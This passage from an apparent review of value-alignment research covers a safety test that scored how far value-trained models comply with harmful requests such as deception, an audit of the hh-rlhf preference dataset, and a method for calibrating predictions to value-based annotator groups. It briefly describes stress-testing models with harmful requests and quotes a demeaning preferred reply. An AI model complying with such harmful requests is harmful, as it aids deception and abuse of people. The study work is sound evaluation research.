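Finally, the researchers told models to disregard a value linked to a harm. A judge model scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with the harmful request). Among models that prioritised universalism, the average score for deception fell from 3.43 to 2.69 when the models were told to disregard universalism, and to 2.91 when they were given a general instruction to be safe. In three newer models without value training, the safety instruction worked better in seven of nine comparisons. Telling models to disregard an unrelated value would help show whether the choice of value matters or whether any such instruction makes them more careful.

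Before any such instruction, the models that prioritised universalism were slightly less harmful on deception than the original Llama 2, which scored 3.51. The other two value-harm pairs in this test showed the same pattern. The results show that training towards a value profile can change a model's safety in ways the profile doesn't predict, but they don't show that value alignment generally makes models more harmful.

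### Auditing preference data

Preference data can encourage values that nobody chose deliberately. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two replies, and a model learns to produce replies like the preferred ones. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a widely used dataset of this kind. Five researchers from Purdue University labelled 6,501 items by dominant value, using seven categories based on 120 academic articles.

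Alpha was 0.85 on 200 items that all five team members labelled independently, compared with about 0.5 for the original value datasets. But by then the team had held several rounds of discussion and practice labelling, and four of the five had graduate-level education in related fields. The team came from four countries, but a shared procedure removes many of the differences that people's backgrounds might otherwise introduce.

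For example, the team's categories separate "information seeking", for practical and immediate needs, from "wisdom/knowledge", for deeper understanding. A question about where to get a flu vaccination belongs to the first. A question about which branch of the military has the most personnel belongs to the second, but an outsider could reasonably put it in the first. The 0.85 shows that trained colleagues could apply the rules consistently. To test whether others could too, researchers would need to give the written guide to people who had not joined the discussions.

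Information seeking made up 37% of the items, wisdom/knowledge 31%, and justice and rights only 3%. Obi and colleagues worry that a model trained on such data will handle questions of justice poorly. But these categories mostly describe what users asked for. When the researchers trained a program on their labels and applied it to the whole dataset, the preferred and rejected replies had almost the same values:

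| Category | Preferred replies | Rejected replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom/knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

RLHF trains a model on the difference between the two replies in each pair, and this audit found hardly any difference. One likely reason is that both replies answer the same request. The program also read at most 128 tokens, so in a long conversation it may have processed only the part that both versions share. Comparing the two replies within each pair would be more informative. Arora and colleagues' counts allow a rough version of this comparison, and they suggest that the presence of a value does little to predict which reply people prefer.

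The labels also don't show whether a reply upholds or violates the value they name. In one item, a user asks how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred reply jokes about calling women "Wombo". Obi and colleagues rightly criticise the reply, but the item is labelled "civility and tolerance". A developer who rewarded that label would reward this reply too, repeating the public-safety mistake. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) warns that automated value audits can create a false sense of safety if they replace human oversight.

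### Grouping judgements by the value behind them

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) try to group people's judgements by the values behind them, rather than identify which value a text contains. Suppose 100 judgements of a chatbot's reply are based on protecting people from harm, and 80 of them call the reply unsafe. Another 100 are based on free expression, and 20 call it unsafe. A program that estimates a 50% chance of "unsafe" matches the overall average but is off by 30 percentage points for each group. Parappan and Henao want a program to be calibrated within every group, meaning that its estimated probability for an answer matches how often the group gives that answer.

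The groups are based on the written reasons for a judgement, an existing list of values, or annotators' demographic details. The model learns a separate adjustment for each group, and for most tasks, training also penalises it when its estimates for a group don't match that group's answers.

This improved predictions on every dataset tested. On ValuePrism, grouped by Schwartz's values, the program ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 89% of the time, compared with 72% for a program trained only on majority labels. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated. On hh-rlhf, it identified the preferred reply 64% of the time, compared with 61%.

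It's less clear that the groups capture the values behind people's judgements. GPT-4 wrote ValuePrism's judgements and the reasons for them, so they aren't evidence of disagreement between people. The groups in hh-rlhf come from Value Imprint, whose labels describe the conversation rather than the person who chose between the replies. In a third dataset, real people rated the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, but the groups are demographic, and Parappan and Henao accept that demographics are only a proxy for values.

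The program also has to know which value group a judgement belongs to before predicting it. When the groups came from written reasons, the test used the reason attached to the judgement it was predicting, which may have revealed part of the answer. A chatbot deciding how to reply to a new user wouldn't have that information.

Parappan and Henao do not assign each annotator a fixed set of values. This is sensible because the same person may put safety first in one case and free expression in another. Even with perfect calibration, a developer would have to decide how much weight to give each group before allowing or blocking a reply.
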